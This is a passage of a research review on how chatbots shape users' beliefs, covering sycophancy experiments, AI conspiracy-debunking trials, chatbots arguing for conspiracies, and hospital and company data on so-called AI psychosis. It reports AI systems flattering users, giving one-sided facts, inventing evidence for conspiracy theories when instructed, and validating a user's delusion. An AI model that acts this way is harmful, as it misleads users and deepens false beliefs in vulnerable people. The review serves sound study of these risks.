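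A more serious limitation is that nobody in the experiment worked without a chatbot. In Wason's original version, people chose their own test sequences, and they overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess. So GPT-5.1 may have misled participants no more than they would have misled themselves. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have responded as it did because it treated the task as helping participants verify an idea. Still, the experiment shows that two true examples chosen to fit someone's guess can leave them more confident in a wrong answer.

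### Politics and personal quarrels

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on American political issues with a total of 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

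Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effect. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to correct for the flattery.

The third experiment bears most directly on selective truth. Rathje and colleagues tested two versions of the sycophantic chatbot, one that supplied facts on the user's side and one that only validated the user. The one-sided facts made users' views more extreme and more certain, whereas validation increased their enjoyment. On this evidence, gushing is the wrong warning sign, because a dry list of supporting facts may do more than praise to change someone's mind.

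These results are from a preprint, and an attitude to gun control is not a fringe belief. The sycophantic chatbots had also been instructed to behave that way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard chatbots.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a more common kind of conversation, in which someone describes a quarrel and asks who was right. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where readers of an online forum had judged the narrator wrong, then read an AI reply that sided with either the narrator or the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

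On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The results from the real disputes are more relevant here, because those participants discussed their own lives with a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

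The study also suggests how this happens. The sycophantic chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. It could have reported every event accurately and still left the user with a one-sided picture of the quarrel. However, Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots and did not include a group without one. Part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people feel less justified, in which case the sycophantic one may have left them roughly where they started.

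### Why the flattery persists

Companies may have little commercial reason to remove flattery, because users tend to like it. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked whether people approve of the more accurate assistant. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without a persona, as a baseline, and with instructions for three personas: an "objective" one that put accuracy and independent judgment first, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

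Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective persona 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. They also found the objective persona less respectful than any other version, although it was instructed to stay respectful. But the sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline. People seem to like a chatbot about as agreeable as the ones they already have, and to be less happy with one that agrees less.

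People's opinions of the assistant were largely unrelated to whether they changed their minds. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. Users lost confidence more often with the objective persona (13.9% of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6%), but the evidence for an overall difference in confidence loss weakened after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The researchers also can't tell whether users disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. If users disliked the tone, a company could make its chatbot more accurate without losing their approval.

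### What the simulated user lacks

The woman in Chandra and colleagues' model gets information only from the chatbot, while real people also have doctors, friends, newspapers and their own experience. Suppose she has become certain that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot is truthful but always flatters. Then 64% of its replies support her belief and 36% contradict it, a net gain of 0.28 alarming replies per round. A randomly chosen fact from elsewhere has a 40% chance of supporting her belief and a 60% chance of contradicting it, a net loss of 0.2 per fact. One outside fact for every chatbot reply would therefore only slow her drift towards the belief, and two would reverse it.

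*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model of the same problem, in which outside evidence can also reverse a false belief if it is strong and authentic enough. Brooks's consultation with Gemini fits this description. But someone who talks to a chatbot for most of the day, as he did, is unlikely to come across two independent facts for every reply.

Outside sources aren't always independent of the user's theory either. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people often type their hypothesis into a search engine, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects". The search engine then returns pages that match. A woman who checks her chatbot's claims by searching for "mercury fillings fatigue" may get the same selection of evidence again.

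Prior beliefs offer better protection, as the table of starting points showed. Few people are undecided about whether the world is a simulation, and most would start far below 50% on a claim that an amateur had overturned mathematics. The model is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion strengthens than how it begins. Someone who can't judge a technical claim may also let the chatbot set their starting point, as Brooks seems to have done.

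The simulated user also gives her hundredth piece of evidence as much weight as her first. That is correct if the chatbot picks its facts at random, but a sensible person would suspect that a tenth story about an allergic reaction adds little to the previous nine. If she instead gave each supporting reply four-fifths the weight of the one before, the weights 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … would add up to 5. Even endless agreement could then multiply her odds by no more than 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Starting from 50%, she would never get past about 88%. The argument depends heavily on whether real users discount repetition like this, which none of these experiments measured.

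The experiments can show that agreement pushes people in one direction, but they are too short to show that repeated pushes add up. Batista and Griffiths' typical participant finished in 5.4 minutes after seeing two new sequences, and Naveed and Fain stopped each discussion after at most seven exchanges. In the model, no user can become 99% sure in fewer than 12 rounds, and with a truthful chatbot it usually takes several times that many. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran one three-week study in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but it was about people's closest relationships.

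### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated its users

The most direct evidence against this view comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

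The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and overall it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If selective truth works as the model suggests, they should have moved further apart, as 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted. People who had used the chatbot were also somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

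The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely than the ordinary one to raise a supporting argument, and it brought people together less. But it did not push them significantly further apart than they would have been without a chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its bias. If it gives 163 supporting arguments for every 100 opposing ones, 38% of its arguments still go against the user. Someone who leans towards an option has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, so the opposing arguments are more likely to be new to her. If a chatbot tells the woman with the fillings three things she already knows about mercury and also mentions her thyroid, she may end up less convinced than before. The model leaves out this effect because its simulated user hears one fact per round and treats every one as new.

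Conlon and Schwardmann's results also differ from Cheng and colleagues' on what people like. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Naveed and Fain's ratings if people want some agreement but no more than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models and found it about average in sycophancy.

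People who used AI tools at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than other participants did, contrary to the fear that regular users are easier to flatter. But weekly use is a low threshold for heavy use, and these people may differ from the others in many ways besides how often they use AI.

Defenders of the view can answer that deciding how to divide money with a stranger is very different from believing you have discovered a new mathematics. Participants had little invested in their leanings and discussed each decision only briefly, while Brooks spent three weeks on a single idea. The defenders' case depends on what happens to the 38%. An ordinary chatbot seems to offer enough opposing arguments in a short conversation to do more good than harm, but in Brooks's conversations those arguments had almost disappeared.

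## The view that chatbots correct more false beliefs than they create

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematics, but another chatbot, Gemini, talked him out of it. Optimists think that conversations like the one with Gemini are far more common. Someone who believes that the moon landing was faked may have a dozen reasons, such as the flag that seems to wave, and her friends can rarely answer them all. A chatbot can explain that the flag had a rod along its top edge, then answer her other reasons for as long as she keeps asking. If chatbots are mostly accurate, they should correct more false beliefs than they create.

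Thomas Costello, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led most of the experiments that support this view, as well as the one that most weakens it.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered only people who rated their theory at 50 or more. The treatment group then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to persuade that person the theory was wrong. A control group talked to the same model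 about firefighters, the American medical system or whether cats are better than dogs.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points further in the treatment group than in the control group. In the treatment group, 27.4% of people ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not measurably faded. Some people didn't reply, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points would have remained.

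The conversations also weakened belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Across 15 widespread conspiracy theories, average belief fell by about 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group.

The model seems to have done this with mostly accurate claims. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. The model had the same instructions to argue against these beliefs, but it did not significantly lower them. This group was tiny, so the result is only weak evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for something true.

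### Which ingredients matter

Participants may have been persuaded by the facts, but they might also have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral or warmed to a patient listener. To test these explanations, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed the treatment one feature at a time in *Just the Facts*. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
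|---|---|
| Original treatment | 10.9 |
| Chatbot informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning did clearly worse. In that version the model instead used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points or so, so warmth or apparent neutrality may still have a smaller effect.

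The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and added a control group. Average belief fell 14.6 points in the treatment group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and 1.4 points in the control group. A third group received a single message answering each person's reasons for their belief, with no conversation afterwards, and their average belief fell 11.8 points. After adjusting for initial belief, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message produced about 79% of the treatment's effect.

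So much of the benefit could come from one good answer, which is encouraging because people often ask a chatbot a question and leave. But the average was still 65.9, well above 50, so the typical participant left less sure of the theory while still thinking it more likely true than false.

The version in which the chatbot informs rather than persuades looks closest to ordinary use, but the researchers still told that chatbot to supply relevant facts and counterarguments. An ordinary user who describes her theory gives no such instruction and may hope the chatbot will agree with her.

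### Fresh events and a null result

A chatbot can draw on decades of debunking when it discusses the moon landing, but has much less to draw on when a conspiracy theory is only a few days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in such new theories after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited people who suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. One group discussed its suspicions with a chatbot instructed to reduce them, another read a list of the known facts, and a control group discussed something unrelated with a chatbot.

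Compared with the control group, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the effect for older theories. These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the list of facts, which lowered belief by only about a point. Facts seem to help most when someone applies them to the believer's own reasons, which a chatbot, unlike a web page, can do for each user. The model also relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until the facts were known, because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump.

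The longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, a gunman hid on Trump's property in a second apparent attempt on his life. Participants who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about that attempt. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no measurable difference to beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church two and a half weeks after Kirk's death. However, participants who had been through the conversation scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

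*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, found no effect among 25 people who had supported Trump in 2020 and believed that fraud had affected the result. Fifteen discussed election fraud with a chatbot, and ten discussed the best genre of music. The median change was zero on every measure in both groups.

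Conway's study can't establish his conclusion that short factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs tied to mistrust and political identity, though he may be right. In the 2024 study, belief in theories about fraud in the same election fell by 10.6 points, which would be about 0.4 of a step on Conway's five-point scale for strength of belief. If six of every 15 people dropped by one step and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by 0.4 but the median change would still be zero. Conway's chatbot was also gentler, because he wanted it to make people reflect without directly challenging their beliefs.

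### When nobody tells the chatbot to persuade

The debunking experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers instruct it to correct someone, but most people open a chatbot to look something up. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this more ordinary use in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In their survey after the 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to look up politics or current affairs.

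The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Each researched two of the four topics, using a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), then rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

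Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about equally whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. The gains were small, under 0.2 points on the scale. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

The data don't quite support "as effectively". The estimated average effect of doing research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and the plausible range for the difference between chatbots and search ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than this average to 50% more effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range extends beyond those limits, so the result doesn't demonstrate equivalence.

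In a separate trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to support whatever participants already believed, or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This counts against the view that chatbots mislead people by agreeing with them, and it conflicts with the experiments in which one-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme. The task may explain part of the conflict, because someone who looks up criminal justice policy for a paid study has no theory of her own to defend, so a flattering chatbot has less to reinforce.

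The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, suggests that public worries "may be somewhat exaggerated". It also notes that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions, and that models change with each release. This is the optimists' best evidence for accuracy on familiar political topics, but it does not cover fringe theories or long conversations.

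Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, found a smaller benefit that didn't last. They showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions, and their main analysis included about 2,200 participants. One photograph, of a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio, had been shared as evidence of a wave of Amish voters registering for Trump in 2024. One group worked through each image with a fact-checking chatbot, which asked them about the picture, the caption and the source before giving a verdict. Other groups saw links to sources, a written explanation or no correction.

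Right afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. The difference was 0.097 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen member of the chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone. There were signs that the chatbot group had fallen below the control group, but across the three countries this decline was not quite statistically significant.

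This is compatible with the two-month effect in the 2024 study, where the chatbot challenged one belief that the person already held and the researchers later asked about the same belief. Jaidka and colleagues tested whether people had learned to check claims for themselves, which is harder to teach. Their chatbot also followed a script, so the study is a poor guide to what people learn when they ask their own questions. They cite an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India that is closer to such use. Participants who got political information from a chatbot felt they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at spotting misinformation.

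### The same chatbot arguing for the conspiracy

If chatbots persuade by answering people's reasons with relevant facts, they might persuade just as well with false claims that sound like facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they allowed the model to invent evidence.

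For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all of GPT-4o's safeguards. When the model argued against a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, and when it argued for one, belief rose by 13.6. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and about as persuasively. After it supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released by aircraft, to control behaviour.

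The hint from MK Ultra therefore didn't hold up, at least for average effects. Participants even rated the chatbot that argued for the conspiracy more highly, judging its arguments stronger, its information newer, and the chatbot itself no more biased than the other one. A user would have a hard time telling from the conversation which kind of chatbot she had.

Optimists can point to the largest changes in the first experiment, where 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favour raised theirs by at least as much. But part of this gap may come from the scale. Participants had to start at 40 or above to fall by 40 points, and at 60 or below to rise by 40. Since the average participant started at about 55, more people had room for a fall of that size.

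In an exploratory analysis, arguments for one conspiracy theory also increased belief in others that the conversation hadn't covered, and arguments against it reduced belief in them. In the fourth experiment, debunking reduced the proportion of people who would publicly share a post in favour of the conspiracy by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour increased that proportion by at most 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model. People who have privately become more convinced may still hesitate to say so in public, which would limit how far a false belief spreads beyond the user.

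For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy then learned that the chatbot had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where participants had started. In the second, the person who had become 99% sure about chemtrails dropped to 10%. So these new beliefs were easy to correct within minutes, but people who use chatbots in everyday life get no such debriefing.

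The researchers had to correct any false belief they induced, so nobody knows how long one would have lasted. The 2024 study showed that debunking lasts for two months, but this isn't evidence that corrections last longer than false beliefs do.

### Telling the chatbot to stay accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking worked about as well as before, but arguing for a conspiracy became much less effective. The table compares this version with the others and with three of the four newer models from the last experiment. The final column shows how many of the claims supporting the conspiracy were judged false by another AI system with web access.

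| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

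With the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o didn't argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations, and in those it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

That remaining effect is hard to explain by fabrication. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, the most accurate quarter of conversations in favour of a conspiracy still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, almost as much as the average conversation. Here selective truth misled real people, which supports Chandra and colleagues' claim that a chatbot can mislead without stating anything false. Still, a simple instruction removed around two-thirds of the harm, more than their simulations might suggest.

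GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, wasn't told to be accurate but mostly behaved as if it had been. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instruction at least 88% of the time. Companies can evidently build a capable chatbot that resists promoting conspiracies, but in early 2026 most of the leading companies hadn't.

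### From the experiments to everyday use

In these experiments, a conversation with the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. If everyday conversations had the same effects, chatbots would reduce false belief on average as long as they argued against it in more than roughly 48% of the conversations in which they took a side (11.9 ÷ 24.8). Whether they do so would then depend on which side they take when nobody has told them what to argue, which audits can measure.

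The real threshold could be different. The participants who heard arguments in favour were undecided, and may be easier to persuade than sceptics. They also sent only four or five messages on average. The researchers, not the participants, chose which side the chatbot would take. In everyday use, people who already lean towards a theory may ask for help arguing for it, and a chatbot that complies has in effect been told to promote it. Meanwhile, few committed believers are likely to seek out a chatbot that will argue with them, as the 2024 study acknowledges.

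Heavy use might offer some protection. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users also tend to trust chatbots more, which may partly offset their resistance. The pooled analysis was exploratory, and it covered one short conversation with a chatbot following someone else's instructions rather than months of a person's own use.

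Even if chatbots reduce false beliefs on average, some users could still be badly misled. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with a doubtful theory talk to a chatbot that argues against it, and the other ten talk to one that argues for it. If the effects were the same size as GPT-4o's, average belief would fall by 10.4 points, which would count as a success in any trial. The ten would still become more convinced, and if they liked what they heard, they would have the most reason to continue the conversation.

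## The view that the harm is rare and falls on vulnerable people

On this view, the few people whom chatbots badly mislead were mostly ill already or becoming ill. Most heavy users come to believe some errors and receive some flattery, but their beliefs stay roughly the same. Someone who becomes convinced that he has overturned mathematics would have had a crisis even without a chatbot, though it would have taken another form.

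John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, specialises in psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. It often involves delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. When Torous read about "AI psychosis", a press label and not a diagnosis, he expected a wave of patients, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came.

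### Why illness could explain the serious cases

Before chatbots, roughly 25 people in 100,000 developed a psychotic disorder each year, and about 4 in 1,000 had one at any given time, though estimates vary between countries. If ChatGPT made one user in 1,000 psychotic every year, it would add 100 cases per 100,000 users to the usual 25, raising the rate to five times normal. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so hospitals would surely have noticed an increase that large. The yearly risk to an average user must therefore be far below one in 1,000.

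Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, has a rush of ideas and wants to discuss them at night, when friends are asleep. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He began to spend most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. A journalist who met him a few months later might well have reported that the chatbot use came first.

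Delusions have often involved the technology of the day. Torous points out that patients have long believed the radio or television was talking to them, and nobody concludes that television causes psychosis. But he sees a difference, because a chatbot does reply and can validate an unreasonable thought.

### Two searches of medical records

Unlike Torous, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they searched the hospital's records, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

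The search covered 578,058 records from 215,712 mental health patients between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes with AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to discard accidental matches, which left 73 people. They classed a patient as a case of AI psychosis if chatbot use had made the psychosis worse.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis | Median age |
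|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |

The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the mental health patients, or about one in 7,700. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the 28 had a history of psychiatric treatment, including 25 who had taken psychiatric medication.

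This is close to what the view predicts. Chatbots answer questions at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are starting to experience.

However, the 61% figure is weaker support than it looks, because if chatbots caused psychosis in healthy people, those cases would be first episodes too. To tell whether a chatbot had started an illness or worsened one that was already emerging, the raters had to work out from clinical notes when the symptoms began, using categories that nobody has clinically validated. Doctors may also take a fuller history from a new patient, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use.

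The 0.013% is probably also too low, because it includes only patients whose clinicians recorded the chatbot use, and clinicians did not routinely ask about it. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But a share of hospital patients over three years is hardly comparable to a share of messages, even if the two numbers are close.

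A Danish study found harm on a similar scale. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025. They found mentions of chatbot use by 126 patients, with possible harm to 38, including 11 whose delusions got worse, according to Gazeta.ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026). Those 11 are about 0.02% of the patients whose records were searched. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed to help, for example to ease loneliness.

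Østergaard accepts that the danger falls mainly on people with severe mental illness. But Dupré reports in *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* that Østergaard also thinks intensive chatbot use contributes significantly to strengthening grandiose or paranoid delusions, though he wants more research on causality.

### From 0.07% to a number of people

OpenAI's figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company worked with clinicians to define signs of psychosis and mania, then estimated how often they appeared in real conversations. It put the share at around 0.07% of users active in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, The Decoder calculated, this comes to

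800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week.

If about 4 in 1,000 of those users had a psychotic disorder, the same rate as everyone else, that would be 3.2 million people. OpenAI's estimate is less than a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, because many people with a psychotic disorder are kept well by medication or never mention their symptoms to ChatGPT, and OpenAI also counted mania. But half a million users a week could show signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

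Some of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that its system will raise some false alarms if it is to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system catches all of them, but it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would still flag 0.07% of users, and about five in seven of those would be flagged wrongly.

Even a correct flag doesn't show whether the psychosis or the chatbot use came first. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Long nights with a chatbot might bring on psychosis, psychosis might lead to the long nights, or a drug might cause both. To count the people ChatGPT made ill, researchers would have to know how many of the same users would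 have become ill without it, and OpenAI's figure doesn't include that comparison.

Torous hasn't seen a surge of patients, which is good evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a smaller one. If chatbots raised the number of new psychotic disorders by a tenth, they would cause about 30,000 extra cases a year among 1.2 billion users. A clinic that normally sees 50 new patients a year would see 55, which is well within normal yearly variation.

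### Conversations, support groups and psychologists

The other estimates measure different things. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The second model found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations a day.

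A conversation can be rated "severe" even if the user isn't ill. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, a conversation qualifies if Claude confirms someone's self-diagnosis without caveats. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Distortion most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare.

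These are also rates per conversation, not per person. If severe conversations were spread at random, someone who has 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99924¹⁰⁰⁰). If they came mostly from a few people who return to the same theory every night, almost everyone else would have none. The view that harm is concentrated requires something like the second pattern. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so their data can't show which pattern is correct.

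The overall rate also understates the risk outside programming, since about 40% of the conversations involved software development. Roughly 5% of conversations about health and wellness had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, as did about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. The potential for harm rose with signs that the user was vulnerable, as the view predicts. But the same model rated both harm potential and vulnerability from the same text, so a user who sounded distressed may have raised both ratings.

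The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have been through delusional spirals, had collected 414 cases by the time of a BBC investigation, according to a second-hand account by Audience Intelligence. The count is a minimum, since it covers only reported cases. If the true number were a thousand times higher, it would still equal about one in 2,900 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

In April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and 15% reported patients who had developed distorted thinking or delusions in connection with chatbots, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. The share of patients affected must be much smaller. If each of 1,200 psychologists saw 50 patients, and 180 of the psychologists (15%) had one affected patient each, the rate among patients would be 180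 in 60,000, or 0.3%.

That is still more than 20 times the Vanderbilt rate. "Distorted thinking" covers much more than psychosis, which could explain the gap. The methods could also explain it, because the survey asked clinicians about chatbots directly, while the Vanderbilt researchers relied on what clinicians happened to write down.

### People with no history of psychosis

Some people became delusional with no history of psychosis. Psychiatrists at UCSF treated a 26-year-old medical worker who believed she could communicate through ChatGPT with her brother, who had died three years earlier. Joseph Pierre, who led the case report, said the idea had no precursor and arose only during a night of immersive use, according to Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie*. The psychiatrists obtained her chat logs. ChatGPT at first told her that it could not replace her brother,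 but later told her that she was "at the edge of something".

The logs are strong evidence that the belief took shape in the conversation, but we can't tell from them whether the conversation was enough to cause it. The woman had recently worked a 36-hour shift and slept very little. She was grieving, had a history of depression and anxiety, and took stimulants for attention deficit disorder. PsyPost points out that nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from that of the sleep loss or the medication.

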